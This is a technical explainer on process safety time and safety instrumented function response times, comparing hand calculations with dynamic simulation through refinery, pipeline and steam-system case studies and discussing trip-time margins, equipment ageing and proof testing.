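A rough estimate is enough, and a simulation unnecessary, if no plausible error would change the decision. The operator of the drum has at most 7.9 minutes, well short of the 20 or so needed for LOPA credit. Even if the drum filled at half the estimated rate, the operator would have less than 16 minutes. An automatic trip that takes 30 seconds is fast enough even in the 1.6-minute case.

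Hand calculation can also handle a sequence of events if each finishes before the next begins. Soponpalarom describes a liquid valve that sticks open below a high-pressure vessel. The liquid drains away, and then gas flows through the valve into a low-pressure vessel downstream. If the liquid takes 2 minutes to drain and the downstream pressure then climbs from 3 bar to its limit of 10 bar at 0.5 bar per second, the process safety time is 2 minutes 14 seconds. A trip on low liquid level, set at half the starting level, has 74 seconds to act, while a trip on downstream pressure, set at 5 bar, has 10 seconds.

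Results close to the limit need further analysis. Soponpalarom compares a simple calculation sheet with dynamic simulation for two gas vessels. For an inlet separator, the sheet gives 5.5 seconds and the simulation gives 15.3. For a suction scrubber, they give 4.6 and 6.0 seconds. A trip that took 10 seconds would fail both hand checks, but according to the simulation it would protect the separator and be too slow only for the scrubber.

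Soponpalarom says that hand figures are typically more conservative because of the assumptions behind them, but the runaway shows that they aren't always. Before relying on a hand calculation that passes, an engineer should check that the rate cannot rise much above the value in the formula. If it can, they should integrate, use the fastest rate or simulate the process.

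## Dynamic simulation of process safety time

A dynamic simulation calculates how the pressures, temperatures, flows and levels in part of a plant change over time after a failure. It uses the same mass and energy balances as a hand calculation, but solves them for all the vessels, pipes and valves together and recalculates the rates of change at each small time step. The rates can therefore rise, fall or jump as the upset develops. According to PTQ (2025), many modern projects use dynamic simulation for their safety time analysis.

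### How a study works

A simulation study usually begins with a list of failures. *Dynamic Simulation for Risk Analysis* (Berdouzi, Villemur and colleagues, 2018) takes its list from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team asks what could make each flow, temperature or pressure higher or lower than intended, and what would happen as a result. The team then gives each important failure a size and a duration. For example, "loss of cooling" might become "coolant flow drops to zero at minute 60 and stays there".

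The engineer next models the plant in normal operation. This first model can omit vessel sizes, because in a steady process as much material enters each vessel as leaves it. The dynamic model needs them, because material and heat accumulate after a failure, and a vessel's volume determines how fast its pressure or level changes. It must also include the control loops and relief devices. Murillo, Olivier-Maget and Gabas (2019), in *Implementation of Dynamic Simulation to Study the Deviation Consequences*, changed the specifications of one relief device in a simulated chemical plant to see how the vent affected the plant's response.

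If the process involves a reaction, the engineer also needs to know how much heat it gives off. Berdouzi and colleagues simulated a 100-litre reactor in which hydrogen peroxide oxidises sodium thiosulphate. They measured the heat of reaction in a calorimeter and got 599.4 kilojoules per mole, 2.2 percent above the published value. They suggest the difference arose because some of the excess peroxide decomposed, which also releases heat.

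Once the model runs steadily at the plant's normal conditions, the engineer introduces the failure with the safety function switched off. The engineer then measures how long after the failure the simulated values cross the trip point (the time to trip) and the hazardous limit (the process safety time), and repeats the run for other failures and starting conditions.

Switching the safety function back on shows whether it stops the upset. Berdouzi and colleagues found that published analyses rarely include this step. An engineer can also start the protective action later with each run to find the last moment at which it works, such as the 90 and 127 seconds in Varga and Abonyi's reactor.

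Luyben (2012), whose work Berdouzi and colleagues summarise, timed upsets in five processes. In some runs he simulated a complete loss of cooling. In others he halved the heat-transfer coefficient, which measures how easily heat passes through a wall. A thick layer of scale would have roughly the same effect. He recorded how long each process took to reach set limits and called this the safety response time. He also proposed several levels of limit with different actions, so a single run can provide the times for an alarm, a trip and a relief valve.

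### Three alarms that earned no credit

Akintoye and Harrow used simulation to decide whether operators could protect a column that recovers xylene, a raw material for plastics. They first estimated each time by hand, then adjusted it with a model that included the surrounding equipment, pipes and shutdown valves. They simulated three failures:

| Simulated failure | Normal value | Alarm set point | Limit |
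| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerant to a condenser stops, and gas leaves the compressor too hot | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C |
| The valve on the column's vapour outlet closes, and pressure rises | 0.6 barg | 0.9 barg | 5.3 barg |
| Feed stops while a failed level transmitter holds the liquid outlet open | 33% | 20% | 5% |

Pressures in barg are bar above atmospheric pressure. The level is a percentage of the volume of the column's sump.

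In all three cases, the time from the set point to the limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide then recommended as a minimum for an operator. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as independent protection layers. In a LOPA, each alarm therefore gets a PFD of 1 instead of 0.1, and the trip may have to be ten times more reliable to compensate.

The low-level case depends on two faults, a stopped feed and a failed level transmitter. If the feed alone had stopped, a working level controller would have closed the outlet and kept liquid in the sump. The failed transmitter makes the controller open the outlet fully instead. An alarm that used the same transmitter would probably not sound, so the operator might have no warning.

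The times fell so far short of 20 minutes that the hand estimates might well have been enough to rule out relying on the operator. The simulation's extra accuracy is more useful for specifying the trips.

### A pressure that suddenly jumps

*Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns* (Mukharror, Harun and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations of two columns at a refinery complex in Malaysia. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) had raised doubts about whether the relief valves were large enough and whether operators had time to isolate the columns. The simulations measured the time from each simulated failure to the opening of the relief valves, which should open well before a vessel bursts.

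When cooling water failed, the high-pressure alarm on column C-1 sounded after about 7 minutes and the relief valves opened after about 9 minutes. On column C-2, the alarm sounded after 3 to 4 minutes and the valves opened after about 5 minutes. The relief valves were large enough in both cases.

After discussions with plant staff, the refinery began requiring operators to press an isolation switch in the control room within two minutes of the alarm on C-1, and within one minute on C-2. Those deadlines leave almost no time before the relief valves open. The paper cites 10 minutes as a benchmark for operators, and it does not count the alarm as an independent protection layer. This is correct, because putting a one-minute deadline in a procedure doesn't show that operators can meet it.

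The two columns behaved differently when they lost reflux, the condensed liquid that normally flows back into the column. In C-1 the pressure rose by only about 0.4 bar, because the condenser could still condense all the vapour. In C-2 the pressure rose slowly while liquid collected in a drum, then sharply once the drum was full, and the relief valves opened 9 to 10 minutes after the failure.

Dividing the pressure margin of C-2 by the early rate of rise would have badly overestimated the time available. An engineer could fix this by calculating the two stages separately, but would first have to realise that the pressure would rise faster once the drum was full. The simulation showed this change because it tracked the drum level along with the pressure.

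### What an unnecessary trip costs

*Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025), a PTQ article on a refinery steam system, uses simulation to determine how long a trip can safely be delayed. Charlie Gould is a process engineer at Fluor, which did the system's detailed design.

The system makes steam at 125 barg. Five stations reduce the pressure to 50 barg, and five more reduce it to 15 barg. The stations also spray water into the steam to cool it to 230 °C. The new pipes can take 480 °C, but they connect to older carbon steel pipes with a design limit of 280 °C. If the spray water fails, a trip must close a valve at the station's inlet before the wall of the old pipe reaches that limit.

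The spray water comes from a high-pressure supply and a medium-pressure supply. If only the high-pressure supply fails, the medium-pressure supply can cool the steam to 230 °C by itself once the controller has opened its valve far enough. An instant trip at 280 °C could shut the station down unnecessarily, before the controller had time to open the valve that far.

Such a shutdown is expensive because the pipes and valves have to cool and reheat slowly to avoid damage from thermal shock. Recovering from a single unnecessary trip could take several shifts, according to PTQ. A loss of steam could also set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere in the refinery.

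Chemical Processing's *Use Dynamic Simulation To Improve Process Safety* (2019) describes a similar problem in ammonia plants, where safety systems often shut the process down in situations that could become dangerous but don't always, sometimes at substantial expense. It adds that starting up an ammonia plant involves many hazardous activities at once. An unnecessary trip therefore adds risk as well as expense, because the plant has to start up again. Neither article estimates how much a trip costs.

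### A trip that waits

Gould's solution gives each station two trips. The lower one starts a timer when the steam reaches 280 °C. The timer stops if the steam temperature recovers in time. Otherwise, the station shuts down when the timer runs out. The higher trip shuts the station down immediately. The lower trip works much like a human response budget, except that it allows time for a controller to respond instead of a person.

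To find out how long the timer could run, Gould simulated the loss of the high-pressure supply with the medium-pressure valve fixed in its original position. The delay is meant to give the controller time to help, but the trip must still protect the pipe if the controller does nothing. Fixing the valve also meant that the simulation did not need the controller's settings, which engineers do not know until they commission the plant.

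He then simulated a loss of both supplies. The results in PTQ are:

| | High-pressure supply fails | Both supplies fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Steam reaches 400 °C | never (levels off at 393 °C) | 3 min 47 s |
| Old pipe wall reaches 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Trip that protects the pipe | delayed, at 5 min 44 s | instant, at 3 min 47 s |
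| Time left to close the valve | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

The limit on the delay follows from the sum that divides up process safety time:

longest safe delay = process safety time − time to trip − SIF response time

Gould estimates that the SIF takes 15 to 60 seconds to respond. With the slowest response, the delay can be at most 6 min 56 s − 44 s − 60 s, or 5 min 12 s. He chose a delay of 5 minutes, which leaves 12 seconds to spare. If the detailed design needs more time, the engineer can shorten the delay.

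The delayed trip would act too late if both supplies failed. Its timer would start after 6 seconds and run out at 5 min 6 s, exactly when the pipe wall reached its limit. The instant trip covers this case. Gould set it at 400 °C, just above the 393 °C at which the steam temperature levels off when only the high-pressure supply fails. A lower setting would cause the unnecessary shutdowns that the delay is meant to prevent, but raising it would leave less time after a total loss.

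A margin of 7 degrees is small for a simulated temperature. If the steam actually levelled off at 401 °C, the instant trip would shut the station down every time the controller failed to respond quickly enough. That would reduce the benefit of the delay, but the pipe would still be safe.

A partial failure could be more dangerous. Gould's two simulations cover the complete loss of one supply and of both, but as PTQ points out, the system measures only temperature and does not identify which failure has occurred. Suppose the high-pressure supply fails completely and the medium-pressure supply partly, so that the steam reaches 280 °C after 30 seconds and the pipe wall reaches its limit after 6 minutes. These times are invented, but they lie between the simulated ones. The delayed trip would act at 5 min 30 s, leaving only 30 seconds, half of what the SIF might need. The instant trip would help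 only if the steam reached 400 °C by about minute 5. A few more runs would show whether any partial failure leaves so little time.

Delaying a trip also requires the protective action to work as well at the end of the delay as at the beginning. In the steam system it does, because closing the valve still cuts off the heat. In a runaway reaction it may not, because the reaction speeds up as the mixture heats. The mixture in the earlier example took 6.3 minutes to go from the trip point of 90 °C to 120 °C. After a five-minute delay it would be at 107 °C and heating more than three times as fast as at 90 °C, and restoring the cooling might no longer be enough to stop the runaway.

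### How much the answer depends on the model

Two competent engineers can simulate the same failure and get different times because they make different modelling choices. In a master's thesis at Aalborg University, *Selected Process Safety Systems Analysed Using Dynamic Simulations*, Outomuro Somozas (2020) measured how much one such choice changes the result.

The thesis simulates a hypothetical offshore platform where three wells feed a 9-kilometre pipeline on the seabed. A blockage, modelled as a fully open valve that closes, makes the pressure build up behind it. In the simulation, the ordinary emergency shutdown valves fail, which leaves a fast-closing safety valve as the last defence. That valve trips at 155 bar, and the pipe's limit is 170 bar. The thesis calls the time between these two pressures the process safety time, but this interval corresponds to the available response time.

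The pipeline carries gas and liquid together, which makes the friction pressure loss hard to predict. The simulation software offers several formulas, called flow correlations, for this loss. Outomuro Somozas compared four correlations for mixed flow with a simplified friction model that does not account for the flow pattern or the liquid held up in the pipe.

| Blockage | Flow from each well | Four correlations | Simplified model |
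| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of seabed pipeline | 150,000 kg/h | 1.98 to 2.09 s | 2.11 s |
| Start of seabed pipeline | 200,000 kg/h | 1.48 to 1.79 s | 1.83 s |
| End of seabed pipeline | 100,000 kg/h | 154 to 164 s | 177 s |
| End of seabed pipeline | 200,000 kg/h | 100 to 128 s | 211 s |

In the bottom row, the simplified model gives about twice as much time as three of the four correlations do. It also gives more time at 200,000 kg/h than at 100,000 kg/h, although a faster inflow should raise the pressure sooner. The thesis rightly treats the simplified model's results as unreliable.

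This kind of safety valve often has to close within 2 seconds. The five models disagree most about a blockage at the far end of the pipeline, but such a valve is fast enough there whether it has 100 seconds or 211. The disagreement matters more for a blockage at the near end with 150,000 kg/h. Two models give slightly less than 2 seconds and three give slightly more, so whether a 2-second valve passes depends on the choice of model. At 200,000 kg/h, it fails under all five.

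Outomuro Somozas recommends the Tulsa Unified Model, a correlation that other researchers have tested on more than two thousand wells, because it generally gives the shortest time. But at 200,000 kg/h with the blockage at the near end, another correlation gives 1.48 seconds and the Tulsa model gives 1.50. With the blockage a third of the way along, the Tulsa model's time increases from 33.0 to 36.4 seconds as the flow rises from 180,000 to 200,000 kg/h. Outomuro Somozas suspects numerical instability in the software. It is safer to run several credible correlations, use the shortest time, and investigate any result that moves in the wrong direction.

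Modelling the pipe in more detail did not necessarily change the available time much. Outomuro Somozas added rises and falls to a 100-metre section of pipe while keeping its two ends at the same height. With the four correlations, the available time changed by less than 1 percent. The effect could be larger if the whole pipe network had such rises and falls.

### Comparing simulation with hand calculation

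The pipeline results also show when simple division is good enough. If the pressure rises in proportion to the inflow, doubling the flow should halve the time. With the blockage at the near end, one of the correlations gives 3.02 seconds at 100,000 kg/h, so division predicts 1.51 seconds at 200,000 kg/h. The simulation gives 1.58. With the blockage at the far end, the same correlation gives 158.5 seconds at the lower flow, so division predicts 79 seconds at the higher flow, but the simulation gives 102.

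The division works well at the near end because the inflow is filling one small space. At the far end, the gas in 9 kilometres of pipe slows the rise in pressure at the safety valve. The division therefore underestimates the time available there by about a fifth, which is an error on the safe side.

The simulated times for Soponpalarom's two gas vessels were also longer than the hand-calculated ones, 2.8 times as long for one vessel and 1.3 times as long for the other. Because the ratio varies, engineers can't correct a hand calculation by multiplying it by a standard factor. Hand calculations can also overestimate the time, as with column C-2 and the runaway reaction.

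The calculation sheet is simpler to use, as Soponpalarom notes. A simulation takes more data and skill. Gould built his model from a 3D model of the pipes, and Mukharror and colleagues collected data sheets for each relevant piece of equipment, along with the control settings. None of these studies gives the cost of the work. AIChE's *Use Dynamic Analysis to Determine Time to Consequence* says a large model can serve throughout a project's life. The same model can then help with design checks, start-up and troubleshooting, which spreads the cost.

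Engineers can sometimes use a cheaper, low-fidelity simulation for safety analysis, according to an article in Chemical Processing. The simulation team at Emerson, an automation company, helped with the article, so it may be too optimistic about simulation in general, but this advice favours the simpler product. Ahamad and colleagues developed a semi-analytical method, partly a hand calculation, for fired heaters and checked it against a dynamic simulation. A company with many similar heaters could simulate a few of them and use the simpler method for the rest.

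Simulation is most likely to be worth the money when a conservative estimate would lead to an expensive decision. If Gould had assumed that the old pipe was always as hot as the steam, the process safety time for the loss of the high-pressure supply would have been 44 seconds, and he could not have justified any delay. Outomuro Somozas found a similar benefit in flare systems, which burn off gas released in an emergency. In three existing facilities, the simulated peak flow was 13 to 24 percent lower than the steady-state calculation, so the owners may have spare capacity they didn't know about.

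### Failures and physics missing from the model

A simulation covers only the failures that someone has thought to include. If the HAZOP team overlooks a valve that can stick open, no simulation will include that failure, and the plant's shortest process safety time may be shorter than any of the simulated times. The team can also overlook combinations of failures, such as the partial loss of spray water in Gould's system.

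The model can also leave out important physics. A simulation of T2's reactor that included only the intended reaction would have missed the violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent, however small the time steps. Berdouzi and colleagues reduce this risk by testing the actual mixture in calorimeters, which can reveal decomposition reactions that are not in the recipe.

Matching the model to normal operation is a weak test of how well it predicts an accident. In normal operation the relief valves are closed, the drums are partly full and the temperatures are moderate. A model can reproduce these conditions and still be wrong about what happens when a drum overfills or a reaction accelerates. Since engineers cannot cause an accident to check the prediction, they can compare the model with records of smaller upsets, such as a brief loss of cooling. A plant that is still being designed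 has no such records, so they have to rely on laboratory measurements, experience with similar equipment and a margin for error.

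## Specified and measured response times of the trip itself

After its five-minute delay, the trip in PTQ's steam system has 72 seconds left to protect the old pipe. The successive lags from the sensor through to the process determine whether it can act in that time. *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, an AIChE conference paper, lists hardware lags, process lags, delays in the application program and measurement error among the key technical issues in judging whether a safeguard is fast enough.

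### From the sensor to the process

If the process warms at a steady rate, the reading from a sensor in a thermowell soon rises at the same rate but trails by a fixed time, the sensor's time constant τ:

reading at time t = true temperature at time (t − τ)

With a time constant of 20 seconds and a process that warms by half a degree a second, the reading is 10 degrees too low and the trip starts 20 seconds late.

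Many transmitters and logic solvers also smooth the signal with a filter so that a brief spike does not cause a spurious trip. A simple filter delays a steady rise just as a thermowell does, so adding a 5-second filter to the 20-second sensor makes the total lag 25 seconds.

In each cycle, the logic solver reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. If a signal crosses the trip point just after the solver has read its inputs, it waits nearly a full cycle to be read, and the output changes only at the end of the next cycle, so the slowest response takes about two cycles. *Configuring the safety program*, part of a manual for Siemens safety controllers, tells engineers always to assume the maximum response time, and splits the signal's route from sensor to actuator into up to five sections so that they can add up the maximum for each.

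Faults inside the electronics can add more time. A watchdog is a timer that forces a safe state if an expected message fails to arrive, and until it runs out, the system doesn't react to the missing message. ABB's *Safety function response time* gives this formula for the company's safety controllers:

response time = total worst-case delay + longest watchdog difference

The watchdog difference is a module's watchdog time minus its worst-case delay. Suppose three modules have worst-case delays of 20, 40 and 20 milliseconds and watchdog times of 50, 120 and 50 milliseconds. The delays add up to 80 milliseconds and the longest difference is also 80 milliseconds, so the response time is their sum, 160 milliseconds. ABB adds only one difference because it assumes only one module fails at a time.

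Some trips then have a deliberate delay, which may be a few seconds to ignore a spike or five minutes as in the steam system. This delay uses up part of the time between the trip point and the accident.

The valve is usually the slowest part of the trip. In a common design, air pressure holds the valve open against a spring, and the trip releases the air so that the spring can close it. Bigger valves take longer because they have farther to travel and a bigger actuator to empty. How far and how fast the valve must close depends on the hazard. In its 2003 guidance, IEC warns designers that "shut off the steam" is not usually a sufficient instruction. For some heating duties, cutting the flow to less than 10 percent within a minute may be enough, while other hazards need a tight seal within a few seconds. The flow through a valve is rarely proportional to its opening, so a valve that is 90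 percent closed does not necessarily pass 10 percent of the flow.

The process can keep moving towards the accident after the valve has closed. Liquid already in the pipe still flows into the vessel, hot metal keeps heating the fluid, and a heavy compressor takes time to slow down.

### Typical times

PTQ gives typical figures for each kind of device:

| Part of the chain | Device | Typical response time |
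| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Thermowell | 5 to 40 s |
| | Resistance thermometer | 8 to 9 s |
| | Thermocouple | 11 to 12 s |
| Pressure | Transmitter mounted directly | 0.5 to 1 s |
| | Transmitter behind a diaphragm seal | up to 1.5 s |
| | Diaphragm seal with capillary tube | up to 10 to 25 s |
| Level | Guided wave radar | up to 8 s |
| | Non-contacting radar | up to 2 s |
| | Nucleonic gauge | up to 4 to 6 s |
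| Digital signal | Switch | 0.1 to 0.5 s |
| Speed | Proximity or magnetic pick-up | up to 1 s |
| Logic | Solid-state | 0.1 to 0.5 s |
| | Programmable logic controller (PLC) | up to 1 s |
| | Safety manager (a dedicated safety controller) | 0.5 to 1.5 s |
| Final element | Motor control centre | 0.1 to 0.5 s |
| | Hydraulic shutdown valve | 1 to 2 s per inch of valve size |
| | Pneumatic shutdown valve | 0.5 to 1 s per inch of valve size |
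| | Motor running down | several seconds to minutes |
| | Inertia of the equipment | several seconds to minutes |

A diaphragm seal is a thin membrane that keeps a hot or corrosive fluid away from the transmitter. If the transmitter must be some distance away, a narrow liquid-filled tube, called a capillary, carries the pressure to it. The capillary can slow a measurement from one second to 25 seconds, so knowing that a trip measures pressure is not enough to tell how fast it responds.

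These figures are suitable for early design, but they do not replace data for the actual device. PTQ took them from a 2019 conference paper by Paul Garlick, a process engineer at Fluor, and co-authors.

For the steam trip, PTQ adds up four of these delays:

| Component | Fastest | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermowell | 5 s | 40 s |
| Logic solver | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Digital signal | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
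| 18-inch pneumatic valve | 9 s | 18 s |
| Total | 15 s | 60 s |

Even the slowest total fits into 72 seconds, but it leaves out heat that reaches the pipe wall after the valve has closed. It also leaves out the temperature element inside the thermowell, which has its own row in the list of typical times. If the thermowell figure covers only the metal sleeve and the element adds as much as 12 seconds, the slowest total is exactly 72 seconds. PTQ leaves the detailed sum to an instrumentation engineer, who would first have to determine whether the thermowell figure includes the element.

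In this example the sensor may take longer than the valve. With a pressure transmitter, the valve would take nearly all the time.

### Dividing the time among the components

Engineers at Kenexis, Ed Marszal's consultancy, start with a default response time of 10 seconds for every safety instrumented function (SIF), with 1 second for the sensor, 1 for the logic solver and 8 for the final element. Marszal says a modern transmitter typically needs 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and a logic solver about the same, so both are well within their limits. The final element gets the most time because a valve moves at roughly one inch per second. A 6-inch valve takes about 6 seconds, but a 10-inch or 12-inch valve may need more than the 8 seconds allowed.

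His example of an exception is a 30-inch valve, which it may not be practical to close in less than 30 seconds:

| | Default | 30-inch valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | 1 s | 1 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 1 s |
| Valve | 8 s | 30 s |
| Total | 10 s | 32 s |

The engineer records the exception on the valve's data sheet, then checks that this hazard allows at least 32 seconds. By PTQ's ranges, a pneumatic 30-inch valve takes 15 to 30 seconds and a hydraulic one 30 to 60, so the total could be from 17 to 62 seconds. These ranges suggest that the engineer should do the check before ordering the valve.

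For a temperature trip, the 1 second for the sensor does not include the thermowell's delay. That delay adds 5 to 40 seconds to the response time, counted from the moment the process reaches the trip temperature.

The default can also be too slow for the hazard. Marszal mentions an overspeeding compressor, for which the SIF may have only a second or two. A speed pick-up and a PLC at the slow ends of PTQ's ranges would take 2 seconds before the final element started to move, so such a trip needs a faster pick-up and PLC as well as a faster valve.

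Many trips have several sensors or valves, which may respond at different speeds. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a help page for the company's safety software, adds the longest time from each of three groups of devices and checks whether the sum is below the process safety time. Using the longest time is sensible even where a faster device could do the job, because the plant has the slower one in case the faster one fails. If either of two valves can stop the flow and they take 10 and 30 seconds, the process is normally safe after 10 seconds, but it takes 30 if the fast valve sticks.

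The check mark is reliable only if the limit someone typed in is correct. Cenosco measures process safety time from the trip setting, while IEC 61511 counts it from the initial failure. Entering the IEC 61511 figure could therefore allow a valve that is far too slow to pass.

### When the trip is too slow

Suppose the SIF with the 30-inch valve protects a vessel whose pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second after a failure. With a trip point of 7.6 bar and a limit of 10 bar, the SIF has (10 − 7.6) ÷ 0.1 = 24 seconds to act, but it needs 32 seconds.

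Buying a faster valve is the obvious remedy. A larger exhaust port on the actuator lets the air out sooner, and at the fast end of PTQ's pneumatic range the valve would close in 15 seconds, for a total of 17. In a long pipe full of liquid, however, a valve that closes too fast creates a hazard of its own. The moving liquid has to stop, and its momentum becomes a pressure surge, known as water hammer:

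pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

If a valve abruptly stops water flowing at 2 metres per second in a steel pipe where pressure waves travel at about 1,200 metres per second, the pressure rises by 24 bar. The full surge occurs if the valve closes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. In a 3-kilometre pipe that takes 5 seconds, so the valve needs a minimum closing time as well as a maximum.

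Lowering the trip point from 7.6 to 6.5 bar costs less and gives the SIF 35 seconds. But if the pressure sometimes reaches 6 bar in normal operation, the margin against a spurious trip is only half a bar.

When the sensor is the slow part, measuring something else may help more. In a vessel of boiling liquid, pressure rises with temperature, and a directly mounted pressure transmitter responds within a second, while a thermowell may take 40 seconds. Changing the final element may also help. A pump motor can be switched off within half a second, but the pump may then take minutes to run down, which is too slow if the vessel fills in that time.

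Designers can also slow the pressure rise. A plate with a small hole in the inlet pipe limits how fast gas can enter, even if the control valve sticks wide open. If the plate halved the rate, the original 24 seconds would become 48. This is easiest to do during design, because a restriction that protects the vessel may also limit production. If none of these remedies is enough, designers can't take credit for the trip in the LOPA, and the vessel needs another layer of protection, such as a larger relief device.

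### The argument over margin

With the trip point at 6.5 bar, the SIF takes 32 of the 35 seconds available. Engineers disagree about whether that is good enough.

This design fails the common half rule. A 32-second function would need 64 seconds of process safety time, so the trip point would have to be 3.6 bar, far below the normal operating pressure. The slow end of PTQ's estimate for the steam trip also fails, since 60 seconds is 83 percent of 72. To satisfy the rule, the five-minute delay would have to be 48 seconds shorter.

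Marszal rejects the rule. In the Kenexis podcast he says that the whole function only has to finish within the time the equipment has (his MERT), and that some people get the factor of two from a version of the Nyquist sampling theorem. Under that theorem, reconstructing a signal from samples requires more than two samples per cycle of its highest frequency. The theorem concerns how often to measure something, so it does not imply that a valve with 35 seconds to close should close in 17.5.

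He is right about the theorem, but the half rule could still be useful because a SIF that takes 32 seconds when installed may take longer in its eighth year. Dearden treats the margin as an allowance for this ageing. Deposits can make a valve stick or insulate a sensor, and seals can wear or swell even in a clean fluid. The margin has to cover this slowing until the end of the mission time, the period after which the plant restores the equipment to as-new condition. Dearden accounts for sudden random failures in the PFD instead.

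His design requirement is an inequality:

RT(sensor) + RT(logic solver) + RT(final element) < PST − PTD

RT is the response time of each part at the end of its own mission time, PTD is the potential trip delay, and PST, as Dearden uses it, is the available response time.

He offers two models of how a part slows down. T is its response time when new, G the percentage by which it slows each year, and M the mission time in years:

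linear: RT = T × (1 + G × M ÷ 100)

compound: RT = T × e^(G × M ÷ 100)

The half rule starts a SIF at half the limit, so it assumes that the response time will no more than double. By these formulas, linear growth doubles the response time over 10 years when 1 + 10G ÷ 100 = 2, so G is 10 percent a year. Compound growth doubles it when e^(10G ÷ 100) = 2, so G is 10 × ln 2, or about 7 percent a year.

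Dearden calls these rates "disconcertingly high" and says that a SIF expected to slow down that much would raise questions about its design. The rule also does not account for mission time, so it allows response time to grow by a compound 14 percent a year over 5 years but only 3.5 percent a year over 20. A SIF that starts at 75 percent of the limit can still slow by 2.9 percent a year for 10 years, and one that starts at 90 percent can slow by 1.1 percent.

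For a designer with no better information, he suggests these values:

| Equipment | Suggested slowing per year |
| --- | --- |
| Logic, electrical final elements, and sensors that the process does not affect | 0.5% |
| Sensors and actuated valves in clean fluids | 2% |
| Equipment that may suffer deposits, corrosion, biological growth or swollen seals | 7% compound or 10% linear, until tests give a better figure |

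Dearden suggests these values "for want of anything better" and did not measure them. He takes the numbers in the last row from the half rule he is criticising. He also says he does not expect the values to predict the actual slowing accurately.

Applied to the 32-second function over 10 years with compound growth, they still make a large difference:

| | New | Clean fluid, year 10 | Fouling fluid, year 10 |
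| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | 1 s | 1.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Valve | 30 s | 36.6 s | 60.4 s |
| Total | 32 s | 39 s | 63 s |

The half rule requires 64 seconds in both cases. That is about what the fouling fluid needs, as it must be given the source of the growth rate, and 25 seconds more than the clean fluid needs. Both fluids need more than the 35 seconds that the 6.5-bar trip point provides. Even in a clean fluid, the design that satisfied Marszal's test when new would therefore fail it after about four and a half years, when its response time would pass 35 seconds.

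If the plant shortens the mission time by overhauling the equipment in the fouling fluid every 5 years, the total reaches only 45 seconds. Dearden's other remedies are a faster design and one less prone to slowing.

Besides ageing, uncertainty about the available time is a reason for a margin. Dearden's inequality treats that time as known, apart from the trip tolerance, but simulations of the same upset can disagree widely, as they did for the seabed pipeline. An engineer who uses the shortest credible available time and the slowest credible aged equipment has allowed for both uncertainties and gains little by also applying the half rule. An engineer with a single estimate for each should probably keep the half rule, though it is crude, until better estimates are available.

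### Timing the installed equipment

These figures are predictions until someone times the equipment. Plant staff first do this during validation, when they check the installed SIS against its specification before relying on it. A technician starts the trip and times the individual parts, or the whole function, until the valve has closed far enough.

Dearden recommends putting the measured times into the ageing formula in place of the design values. Suppose the designer allowed 30 seconds for a valve that takes 20 when new. In a clean fluid, its response time would grow by 2 percent a year, compounded, reaching 24.4 seconds after 10 years. If the valve takes 28 seconds in year three, it still meets the 30-second specification, but it has slowed by 40 percent and something is probably wrong with it. Dearden would have the plant repair the valve and revise the design or the mission time.

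Later measurements come from proof tests, the periodic tests that look for hidden faults. Two of them are enough to estimate the actual rate of slowing:

G = ln(later time ÷ earlier time) ÷ years between the tests × 100%

A valve that took 30 seconds when new and 33 after two years would take 48 seconds in year 10 if the slowing is exponential (ln(1.1) ÷ 2, or 4.8 percent a year), and 45 seconds if it is linear (5 percent of the original time a year). Two measurements are too few to tell which model is right, and a half-second stopwatch error would change the estimated rate by nearly a percentage point. Dearden suggests testing more often at first, perhaps after 3, 6 and 12 months, then lengthening the interval towards the one that the PFD calculation requires.

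How the technician runs the test affects the result. A shutdown valve may stand open for a year, during which deposits and dry seals can make it stick, and the first stroke may free it. If the technician moves the valve once to check that it works and then times the second stroke, the measured time may leave out the delay that sticking would have caused in a real trip. A test with the pipe empty can also mislead, because flow and pressure change the force needed to close the valve. Feeding an electrical signal into the transmitter can't reveal deposits on the thermowell, but comparing how soon two sensors follow a real temperature change, for example during start-up, might.

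A valve that closes completely but too late has failed the test. The example of a SIF in IEC's 2003 guidance is "close valve #XY123 within 5 s when pressure in vessel #ABC456 reaches 100 bar". The time limit is part of the function, so a valve that takes 8 seconds has not performed it. If a plant counts only valves that stick open as failures, its PFD figures will make the trip look more reliable than it is. A test sheet that records whether the valve closed but not how long it took makes this error almost inevitable.

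### A budget that records where each number came from

A response time usually combines figures from data sheets, settings and stopwatch measurements, and the total doesn't show which figures came from which source. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and two colleagues, all at Siemens, label every term with its source. They built a safety stop for a walking robot that moves small cubes in a cell about 3 metres by 1.5 metres. If a person crosses a light curtain, a safety PLC sends the robot a wireless command to stand still. Cutting the power, the usual way to stop a machine, would make the robot fall over.

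| Delay | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Specified |
| Input delay and filter | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
| PLC cycle | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message | 30 to 39 ms (watchdog limit 192 ms) | Measured (limit configured) |
| Robot receives the command | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 0.3 to 1.0 s | Measured |

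Specified, configured and measured response times can each be wrong for a different reason. A specified time comes from a data sheet, which may assume conditions that the plant doesn't have. A configured time is a setting that someone can change later, perhaps by lengthening a filter to quiet a noisy signal, and this can use up the margin without any change to the hardware. A measured maximum is only the slowest response that occurred during the trials.

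Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, the sum of the longest times. That total includes 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, the slowest they measured, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before the watchdog acts. Using that limit raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers a quarter of a metre in the extra time, so the light curtain would have to be that much farther from the robot.

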